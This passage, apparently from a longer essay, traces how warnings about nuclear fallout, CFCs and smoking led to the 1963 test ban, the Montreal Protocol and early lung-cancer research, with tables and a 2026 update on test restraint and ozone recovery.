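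Some of Strauss's reassurances were false or did not last. He said the boat must have been well inside the danger area, but it was 14 miles outside. In May the AEC's medical staff privately thought it "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover", and officials asked a congressional committee to keep the report quiet. In July the State Department learned that a cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo. According to the National Security Archive, researchers later estimated the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, while the limit for AEC staff was 3.9.

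Calls for a halt came within weeks. On 2 April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on tests and spoke of the bomb's "known and unknown consequences and horrors" (*Stand-still Agreement*). India sent the proposal to the United Nations six days later. In Britain, the opposition leader, Clement Attlee, called for a summit on 5 April, saying the hydrogen bomb threatened civilisation (Hansard, 1954). On 20 April Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least make them safer.

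The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium on 30 April. They argued that the United States was ahead in nuclear technology and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking an agreement. They thought any political benefit would be fleeting and the military disadvantages "far-reaching". The British government was not much keener. When a member of Parliament asked it in March 1955 to support Nehru's proposal, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, avoided the question and pointed out a limit in the proposal's scope (Hansard, 1955).

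Within two months of Bravo, several governments were paying attention to the warning, and the one that mattered most had responded. Its response was about military advantage, so better evidence about health would not have addressed it.

### Stevenson, Pauling and the halt of 1958

During the 1956 US presidential campaign, the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed to stop testing hydrogen bombs. Vice President Richard Nixon called the idea "catastrophic nonsense", and the Soviet premier embarrassed Stevenson by endorsing it. Stevenson lost heavily. Yet in the spring of 1957, a Gallup poll found 63 percent of Americans in favour of stopping tests if all other countries did, including the Soviet Union.

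That May, the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling spoke against testing at Washington University in St. Louis. He then drafted a petition with two scientists there, Barry Commoner and Edward Condon. They wrote that any added radiation damages human health, and called for an international agreement to end the tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. When Pauling delivered the petition to the United Nations in January 1958, it had 9,235 signatures from 44 countries, and the total later passed 11,000.

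President Dwight Eisenhower said the campaign looked almost like an organised affair. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered Pauling to say who had helped collect the signatures, and he refused. Scientists had reason to be nervous about such attention, because after the war the FBI and a congressional committee had used leaks and hints of communist sympathies against members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which lobbied for civilian control.

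The AEC kept replying that the danger was tiny. Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, argued in 1957 that fallout was a very small risk compared with others people accept every day. Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, compared the danger to that of being an ounce overweight.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Libby and Teller stressed the risk to each person, while Pauling stressed the total number of deaths. Suppose fallout raised each person's chance of a fatal cancer by one in 100,000. Nobody would notice such a risk in their own life, and no doctor could tell which cancers fallout had caused. But the world then had nearly three billion people, so almost 30,000 of them would die.

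Scientists also disagreed about whether very small doses do any harm, and nobody could settle that in the 1950s. Campaigners sometimes presented the estimates as more certain than they were. In a February 1955 parliamentary exchange (Hansard, 1955), the Labour politician Philip Noel-Baker cited the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant's estimate of 1,800 affected babies as if doctors had already seen these cases.

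In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced a halt to testing. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union also refrained, and Britain joined. The suspension lasted nearly three years, although no treaty required it.

Historians disagree about what moved Eisenhower towards a test ban. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), Lawrence Wittner credits the protest movement, citing government records that show officials worried about world opinion. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, argued in 1958 that the United States was losing ground by continuing to test. Benjamin Greene, in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007), emphasises who was advising the president. Eisenhower had been interested in a ban for years but heard mostly from Strauss, Teller and their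 allies, who opposed it. In late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, he brought a new committee of scientists into the White House. In April 1958 the committee told him that a ban would on balance favour the United States, and that summer experts from both blocs agreed that a network of stations could detect most violations.

These accounts are compatible. Protest led Dulles to think testing was politically damaging, and the new advisers convinced Eisenhower that stopping was safe. The Joint Chiefs had objected in 1954 that stopping would be unsafe, and four years of public alarm had not resolved that objection.

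### What the baby teeth could show, and when

The most famous evidence about fallout came from St. Louis. Commoner, Condon and other scientists and residents founded the Committee for Nuclear Information there in March 1958. Women made up more than half of its 185 charter members, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. That year the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* that baby teeth could show how much strontium-90 children were absorbing. The committee launched its Baby Tooth Survey in December, under the physician Louise Reiss. Volunteers collected teeth through schools, and each donor received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The US Public Health Service paid for a laboratory, even though the research embarrassed another government agency.

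Reiss published the first results, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, in *Science* in November 1961. The paper covers 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960, and mainly shows that the method worked. Children start losing baby teeth at about six, so the survey always measured strontium-90 absorbed several years earlier. The table gives the levels Rosenthal later reported for St. Louis, in picocuries per gram of calcium (a picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute).

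| Child's year of birth | Strontium-90 in baby teeth | Year the child turned six |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–54 | 0.45 | 1958–60 |
| 1956 | 2.19 | 1962 |
| 1957 | 2.79 | 1963 |
| 1958 | 3.46 | 1964 |
| About 1963 | 10.6 | About 1969 |

The dates rule out some popular claims about the survey's influence. Eisenhower announced his temporary halt to testing in August 1958, four months before the survey began, but the encyclopedia dates the halt to 1959 and suggests that the survey probably contributed to it. The survey's best-known finding, that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, came too late to affect the treaty. When it was signed, the children born in 1963 were infants or not yet born, so they had no baby teeth to give to the survey. CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) reports a similar figure just before crediting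 the survey with speeding up the ban.

In 1963, in time for the debate over the treaty, the survey announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951. Eric Reiss, a physician married to Louise Reiss, presented tooth results to the US Senate in favour of the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. This supports the modest claim in Alvarez and Mangano (2022) that the results mattered for ratification, but not the claim in The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) that the survey persuaded President John F. Kennedy to sign.

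Researchers could use the teeth to measure children's exposure to fallout, but not any harm it caused. Even around 1971, Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of such levels were unknown. But the survey turned a dispute about invisible dust into a measurement from children's own teeth, which parents could understand without trusting either the AEC or Pauling.

### Why the treaty came in 1963

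The voluntary halt ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Two months later it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States returned to atmospheric tests in April 1962, and that year the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Kennedy announced new talks in June 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text in Moscow in ten days, and their foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

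There is good documentary evidence that public alarm contributed to the treaty. The preamble states a wish to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", and one clause forbids an underground test if it spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. In a televised address on 26 July, Kennedy spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", though he conceded that their number might seem statistically small. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave the main credit to Pauling and to two protest groups, Women Strike for Peace and SANE. Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

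However, some of the American public support for the treaty followed Kennedy's decision to pursue it. Early in the summer of 1963, letters to Congress ran about fifteen to one against a ban. Kennedy's allies, including Cousins, campaigned for ratification, and by September polls showed about 80 percent in favour. American and British protest also cannot explain why Khrushchev agreed, although the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who also worried about fallout, had pressed Soviet officials for a partial ban in 1962.

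The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explains the timing better. On 28 October, as the crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. The crisis created an opportunity to adopt a proposal that diplomats had already drafted. Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric ban in 1959, and the United States and Britain had presented a draft treaty in August 1962, but Khrushchev had rejected both.

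Both leaders also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In February 1963 the Defense Department sent Kennedy a study of how a test ban would affect the number of nuclear states, and in March he said that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 of them. When the Moscow talks opened in July, Kennedy told the American negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop China's programme. But the treaty was a weak way to stop the bomb from spreading, because it still allowed underground testing, and China refused to sign it.

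The treaty's exemption for underground tests may be the most important part of the explanation. Negotiators had tried for years to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. By 1963 it was asking for at least seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three. Atmospheric tests could be detected from outside the country, so exempting underground tests avoided the dispute. It also let the weapons laboratories keep testing, since they had shown in 1957 that they could contain a nuclear explosion underground.

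Underground testing was thus a substitute that did the same job without the suspected harm. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States pursue a vigorous underground programme. They and the Senate would very likely have rejected the ban without underground testing, however alarmed people were about fallout in milk.

The most plausible reading is that public alarm made atmospheric testing politically harder from 1954 and did much to shape the treaty. It did not determine the date, and could not have secured the treaty alone. The treaty came nine years after Nehru's appeal, compared with a lag of less than two years for recombinant DNA. The people who gave the warnings in 1954 had no control over the tests, and the governments that did were competing with each other.

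### What the treaty changed

Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk peaked at a monthly average of 38 picocuries per gram of calcium in June 1963 and had fallen to about 9 by 1967. The treaty explains only part of the decline in the first years, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both finished their atmospheric tests by the end of 1962. Both countries had stopped and restarted before, but neither resumed atmospheric testing after 1963.

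The level then stayed near 9 for four years. Rosenthal inferred that fresh strontium was still entering the environment. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, were testing above ground at the time. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980.

The campaigners were right that fallout was dangerous, even if they could not prove it. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers among Americans (range 11,300 to 212,000). The cause was iodine-131, another radioactive substance that reached children through milk. It decays within weeks and leaves no lasting trace in teeth.

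The arms race continued after the treaty. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, of which 215 were in the atmosphere, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Most of the rest took place underground after 1963. Alvarez and Mangano seem right to conclude that the treaty did not slow the nuclear buildup, and also to call it the first global environmental agreement.

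The treaty may have made a full ban harder to achieve, because it banned the kind of testing that frightened parents. The St. Louis committee changed its name to the Committee for Environmental Information and turned to other kinds of pollution. Countries did not agree on a treaty against all nuclear tests until 33 years later.

### Testing restraint in late 2026

The United Nations General Assembly adopted that treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996. It has 188 signatories and, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 ratifications. It is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Even so, no country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2017 (Hall, *30 years later*,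 2026).

That restraint is now under strain. In the autumn of 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that a different department tests nuclear weapons, and that the order might have meant missile tests. By September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the administration had taken no active steps that year towards an explosive test but was probably still exploring its options. Later that month, the state outlet RT (2026) reported that the Russian foreign ministry had called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium. On 30 September the United States set off an underground blast in Nevada using chemical explosives, which NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the weapons programme, described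 as practice in detecting small nuclear tests.

Detection is again the main obstacle. The United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a force of about ten tons, roughly one and a half million times smaller than Bravo. The Arms Control Association said in October that the monitoring data are inconclusive. Inspectors cannot visit the site on short notice until the treaty is in force. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York that month, but none has described the results. The US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The current accusations all concern very small explosions, and nobody has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere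 since China did in October 1980.

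## Why did warnings about CFCs win an aerosol ban in four years and then stall until 1985?

The test ban restrained a handful of governments, whereas private companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and hundreds of millions of people used them. Researchers at General Motors developed these compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon in the 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them to propel hairspray and deodorant, blow foam and clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

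In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Four years later the United States banned them from most spray cans, but governments took another nine years to agree on limits for refrigerators, foam and solvents, which release the same chemicals.

### How one chlorine atom destroys so much ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. There is so little ozone that, if compressed to ground-level pressure, all of it overhead would normally form a layer about three millimetres thick.

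CFCs reach the stratosphere because they are so stable. Rain does not wash them out and nothing lower down breaks them apart, so they drift upwards over several years until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A free chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that oxygen atom to a free oxygen atom and can break down more ozone. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, and a single atom can repeat this cycle tens of thousands of times before it leaves the stratosphere.

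The damage also continues long after people stop using CFCs. CFC-12, a common refrigerant and propellant, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 102 years, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021).

### The supersonic aircraft dispute

The first warnings about the ozone layer concerned chemicals other than CFCs. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen warned that nitrous oxide from fuel and fertiliser might deplete it. Two Americans, Halstead Harrison and Harold Johnston, warned that exhaust from planned fleets of supersonic airliners would damage it. Few scientists supported them publicly, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). In 1975 a large US government study agreed that nitrogen oxides from such fleets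 threatened the ozone layer, and found that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone six times more efficiently than nitrogen oxides.

Congress stopped funding the American airliners in March 1971, largely over cost and noise. Andersen and colleagues suggest that this study and the warnings led to that decision, but the study came later. The dispute mattered more for the CFC debate that followed. By 1974 chemists had studied how catalysts destroy ozone, the government was paying for research on the stratosphere, and politicians had heard that a thinner ozone layer could mean more skin cancer.

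### Two chemists and the spray can

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs with an instrument he had invented, and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1972 DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what the gases might do to plants and animals. Nineteen companies formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research.

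In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, published a theory in *Nature* of what would happen when CFCs reached the stratosphere. There was little immediate reaction. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and scientists didn't expect noticeable losses until the middle of the 21st century.

Later that year Molina and Rowland presented the work at an American Chemical Society meeting and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. They told reporters that losing even 10 percent of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They made a limited request, like the biologists who had published the Berg letter that summer, but they had no standing with the people who would have to comply.

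The aerosol industry fought the warnings. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, as tobacco companies had done for twenty years. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. According to Andersen and colleagues, companies also tried to discourage federal funding of ozone research and to blacklist academics who spoke out. DuPont was more conciliatory. It asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence and promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It also warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

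Consumers and companies acted before the evidence was in. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Other large companies, including Gillette, did the same and advertised against products that still contained them. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that these moves put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

Most regulators were slower. Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays in the same month as Johnson Wax's announcement, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. But a federal task force was waiting for a report from the National Academy of Sciences, and in July the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's case for lack of evidence. When the Academy reported in September 1976, it supported Molina and Rowland's theory but advised the government to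 postpone regulation. Two federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, but almost every American company had switched away from CFCs by the time the ban on non-essential aerosol uses followed in October 1978.

CFCs were in mass use but hardly entrenched in spray cans, because companies could easily switch to hydrocarbon gases that cost less. In Mexico, the savings were so large that the aerosol industry itself led the change, with government support.

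However, cheap substitutes alone were not enough to get CFCs out of spray cans. Most European countries kept CFCs in their cans for years, although European companies were already selling CFC-free cans in the United States. Europe and the United States had the same science and access to the same propellants, but their consumers and governments responded differently. No accident or measured loss of ozone explains the American ban, so the public warning probably deserves much of the credit.

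### Why the next step did not follow

Cosmetic and convenience sprays made up about 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976. Once those sprays were gone, the American public lost interest. The remaining CFCs were hidden inside refrigerators, car air conditioners, insulation and factories, and were also harder to replace.

| | Spray cans | Refrigerators and air conditioners |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes in the 1970s | Cheaper gases, already available | Mostly too toxic, too expensive or not yet in production |
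| What a switch required | A different propellant | New chemicals, and often new compressors |
| Who could start it | Shoppers, or one company | Chemical and equipment makers together |
| First national limit in the United States | 1978 | After the 1987 treaty |

For a while, federal officials tried to go further. In November 1979 a second Academy report estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16.5 percent of the ozone. In April 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that the United States intended to freeze production at the 1979 level, and in October it outlined further rules. DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The EPA's plan drew heavy criticism at congressional hearings in July 1981 on protecting small businesses from the rules. The new administration of President Ronald Reagan also had little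 sympathy for the plan.

In reports in 1982 and 1983, the Academy lowered its estimate of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. Its earlier reports had supported the case for regulation, and this honest revision made that case much weaker. Maxwell and Briscoe think public interest had already faded so much that the industry hardly needed to lobby.

DuPont also stopped funding its research on substitutes. By the late 1970s its chemists had identified several candidates, but they were either too toxic or too costly. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Officials were reluctant to restrict CFCs without substitutes, and companies would not develop substitutes while CFCs were legal and cheap.

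Alternatives to CFCs were scarce partly because companies had little reason to look for them. Once rules were on the way, Bell Laboratories and AT&T took about a year of research to announce a cleaning fluid, made from orchard and forest products, that could replace half the use of one CFC solvent. Car makers and the EPA soon had recycling equipment that halved the emissions from servicing car air conditioners. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15 percent of former CFC uses had switched to related fluorinated chemicals. Other technologies, better containment and doing without accounted for the rest.

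The 1978 American ban limited the use of CFCs in spray cans but not their total use. People bought more refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, and by the mid-1980s growth in these uses had more than offset the reduction from spray cans.

### The hole and the treaty

In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research, share information and adopt suitable policies, but did not require them to cut anything. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect the atmosphere.

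Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above Antarctica had fallen sharply every southern spring since at least 1981. Several research stations had recorded a drop of about 20 percent in 1981, but nobody published it or checked with other stations. Japanese scientists published the first report in 1984 without recognising its importance. The specialists most involved in ozone policy were not watching Antarctica, because no model had predicted trouble there.

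The models behind the Academy's reassuring estimates of 2 to 4 percent left out reactions on cloud particles. In winter a ring of wind traps very cold air over Antarctica, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the surface of the cloud particles convert inactive chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when the sun returns. This loss was already under way when the Academy published its estimates.

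Farman and his colleagues blamed CFCs but could not prove it, and other scientists argued for natural causes. The image of a "hole" still made the danger easy to grasp. By 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups wanted CFCs phased out within ten years. One campaigner warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

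In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began reviewing the evidence using company figures on rising production. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. In September, just after the Alliance announced its own change of position, DuPont publicly supported international limits.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Almost immediately afterwards, research aircraft measured chlorine monoxide inside the ozone hole, which was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 percent in winter. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would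 phase out CFCs entirely. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

### Did DuPont, the science or the hole produce the treaty?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests did much to shape the agreement. The loss of the aerosol market had left American producers with too much capacity, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. Substitutes were a more attractive business because DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would accept the higher price because the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not pay it while CFCs were freely available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It also preferred a treaty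 to a strict American law, which would have left its European competitors free to keep selling CFCs.

The argument explains why DuPont came to want some regulation after fighting it for twelve years, but not why it changed its position when it did. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont knew of possible substitutes then but cut its research on them. By 1986 the ozone hole had appeared, the EPA was calling for drastic cuts and CFC production was growing again. Steed and the Alliance's director believed that harsh domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves list the hole and the threat of American regulation alongside DuPont's interests as reasons for the change.

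DuPont was also cautious about changing course, wanting 20 to 30 years for the transition when the EPA wanted ten. It profited less than it had hoped, because electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to skip cleaning altogether. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set limits on some of the substitutes. DuPont could not foresee these setbacks in 1986, so they are little evidence of its motives then, but they do show that it did not control the outcome.

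Some opponents of the ozone theory even claimed that chemical companies had invented the problem to sell new products when their patents ran out. That is hard to believe, because the companies spent years attacking the theory. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part in the decision.

DuPont said it followed the science. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the 1988 decision during the week it was made. That may be true, but the company had made its main change of direction in 1986, before anyone knew what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Science did influence that earlier decision, through Steed and McFarland's modelling. Their result depended on how fast production was growing, which DuPont could calculate without knowing the cause of the hole.

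Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, credited a new kind of environmental statesmanship. Diplomats had done a lot by early 1985, but the Vienna Convention also shows the limits of what they could achieve without stronger public pressure. News of the ozone hole supplied that pressure, much like one of Birkland's focusing events. The news was sudden, although the ozone loss had been building for years.

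The ozone hole therefore seems to best explain why governments acted when they did. DuPont's change of position made it much easier for them to agree on actual cuts, and the company's commercial interests help explain that change. If CFCs had still been highly profitable, with no substitute in sight, the United States would probably have faced an industry united against the treaty, and the limits would have come later or been weaker.

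### What the 1974 warning contributed to 1987

When Farman's team found puzzling measurements, the warning and eleven years of work on chlorine had already given them a possible cause to investigate. Without the warning, scientists might have spent years on other explanations before governments considered limiting CFCs.

The warning had less to do with the team's measurements, because the British station had been recording ozone since the 1950s. The controversy did lead to other monitoring. The industry built a reliable system for reporting CFC production, which DuPont used in its 1986 review, and the industry's research panel later helped fund investigations of the hole. The computer models also improved, although they did not predict the hole.

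The treaty framework had an equally long history. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued its first global statement on the risks of ozone depletion in 1975 (WMO 2025). The UN Environment Programme held the first international meeting on the subject in March 1977 and was working on a convention by 1981. When the ozone hole became news, governments already had an agreement to which they could add binding limits, and their officials knew the science and each other's objections. They adopted the Montreal Protocol only 28 months after Farman's paper. In Kingdon's terms, the problem suddenly became urgent after specialists had spent years preparing a proposal.

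The first warning also unintentionally left DuPont with less reason to defend CFCs when the second round began, because the loss of the spray-can market had made them less profitable.

Without Molina and Rowland, someone else would probably have connected CFCs to ozone loss within a few years. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust, also worked out in 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone. But even a delay of a few years would have mattered, because each year's emissions stay in the air for decades.

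### How much harm the rules prevented

Several research groups have tried to estimate the "world avoided" by the Montreal Protocol. They model the atmosphere as if emissions had kept growing as they did before 1987, then compare the result with what the treaty achieved. Willi and colleagues summarise the studies as showing that ozone would have been highly depleted across the globe by the middle of this century. The EPA has estimated that full compliance with the protocol will prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States.

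Such estimates probably overstate the effect of the 1987 treaty. They assume that governments would have done nothing for decades while the ozone layer disappeared, but a worsening hole would surely have led to controls at some point. The figures show how dangerous unlimited use of CFCs would have been, but not how much harm one treaty or one warning prevented.

Willi and colleagues asked what would have happened if the whole world had acted on the warning in 1975. They divided past CFC production by use and reduced each use by the amount they thought existing technology allowed. For example, they cut aerosol use by 97 percent and rigid foam use by half. They then estimated how quickly each product released its CFCs, since a spray can releases them in the year it is made but foam insulation can hold them for decades. From these emissions and the lifetime of each gas, they calculated how much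 ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have reached the stratosphere.

The peak would have been about 20 percent lower outside the polar regions and about 30 percent lower over the poles. Levels outside the polar regions would have returned to those of 1980 about 20 years sooner. But a smaller, shallower ozone hole would still have formed, because people had released too many CFCs before the 1974 warning, which came almost as soon as anyone understood the problem.

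The scenario is politically very generous in assuming that every country acts at once, on a theory many scientists still doubted. Willi and colleagues say they are not criticising the course governments took. McFarland, one of the DuPont scientists behind the 1986 review, was a co-author of the paper.

### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the last complete international assessment, in 2022, projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, is due at the end of this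 year.

The ozone hole still varies a lot with the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of wind around Antarctica and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their level in 2000, the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.

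Some of the remaining emissions come from ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Scientists can detect such emissions only where they have instruments. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

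## Why did warnings about smoking take decades to produce strong rules?

Companies that filled spray cans could replace CFCs with a cheaper gas, and few customers noticed. Cigarette companies had no such option, because smokers were addicted to nicotine and the smoke that delivered it made them ill. Cigarettes were also deeply entrenched by 1950, when researchers in the United States and Britain published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The first national law in the United States came 15 years later and required only a mild warning on the packet.

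### A habit older than the evidence

Americans smoked 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900, according to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024). Most tobacco users at the time chewed tobacco or smoked pipes and cigars. Machines then made cigarettes cheap, companies advertised them nationally, and the US Army put them in soldiers' daily rations during the First World War. Consumption reached 1,485 per adult in 1930 and 3,522 in 1950, or nearly ten a day. In Britain, 80 percent of men smoked in 1950, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005).

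People had objected to cigarettes long before that, and by the early 1920s fifteen American states had banned their sale, manufacture, possession or use. The Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States* describes how temperance groups and churches led the campaign on moral grounds as much as medical ones, without the support of a medical consensus. Some shops evaded the bans by selling overpriced matches and giving away cigarettes with them. Support collapsed after the First World War made cigarettes a symbol of the American soldier, and Kansas repealed its ban in 1927. The campaigners had acted while the habit was still fairly easy to stop, but they had no convincing evidence to defend the laws once cigarettes became popular.

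Early opponents of smoking also made wild claims. One writer warned in 1912 that smokers would naturally progress to alcohol and then morphine, and a doctor claimed in 1930 that 60 percent of babies born to mothers who smoked died before the age of two. In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey suggested that inhaled smoke was probably helping to cause the lung cancers they were operating on. Ochsner's colleagues discounted the idea because they knew him as "an anti-smoking enthusiast". This looks like a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false.

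Other researchers were largely ignored. In 1938 the American biologist Raymond Pearl reported that smokers died younger. German researchers published studies in 1939 and 1943 that compared lung cancer patients with healthy people and found more smokers among the patients. English-speaking scientists rarely cited the German studies until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

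### The studies of 1950

Five studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer in men appeared within nine months in 1950, as Thun recounts in *When truth is unwelcome*. All were case-control studies, which compare the histories of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who don't (the controls).

Ernest Wynder, who started the largest American study, was a medical student with no training in statistics. He had watched the autopsy of a man with lung cancer whose widow said he had smoked two packs a day. Wynder's co-author, the surgeon Evarts Graham, was a heavy smoker who at first saw no need for the study.

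In London, the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill expected to find that road tar or car exhaust was causing lung cancer. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported on 709 lung cancer patients from twenty hospitals. For each one, interviewers also questioned a patient without cancer of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. The table compares the results for men.

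| | Wynder and Graham | Doll and Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 605 | 649 |
| Nonsmokers among them | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Nonsmokers among the comparison patients | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Heavy smokers among the men with lung cancer | 51.2% | 26.0% |
| Heavy smokers among the comparison patients | 19.1% | 13.5% |

The two teams used different definitions. Wynder and Graham counted a man as a nonsmoker if he had averaged less than one cigarette a day for 20 years, and as a heavy smoker if he smoked more than 20 a day. Doll and Hill's cutoff was one a day for a single year for nonsmokers and 25 a day for heavy smokers. They also left nonsmokers out when they calculated the percentages of heavy smokers.

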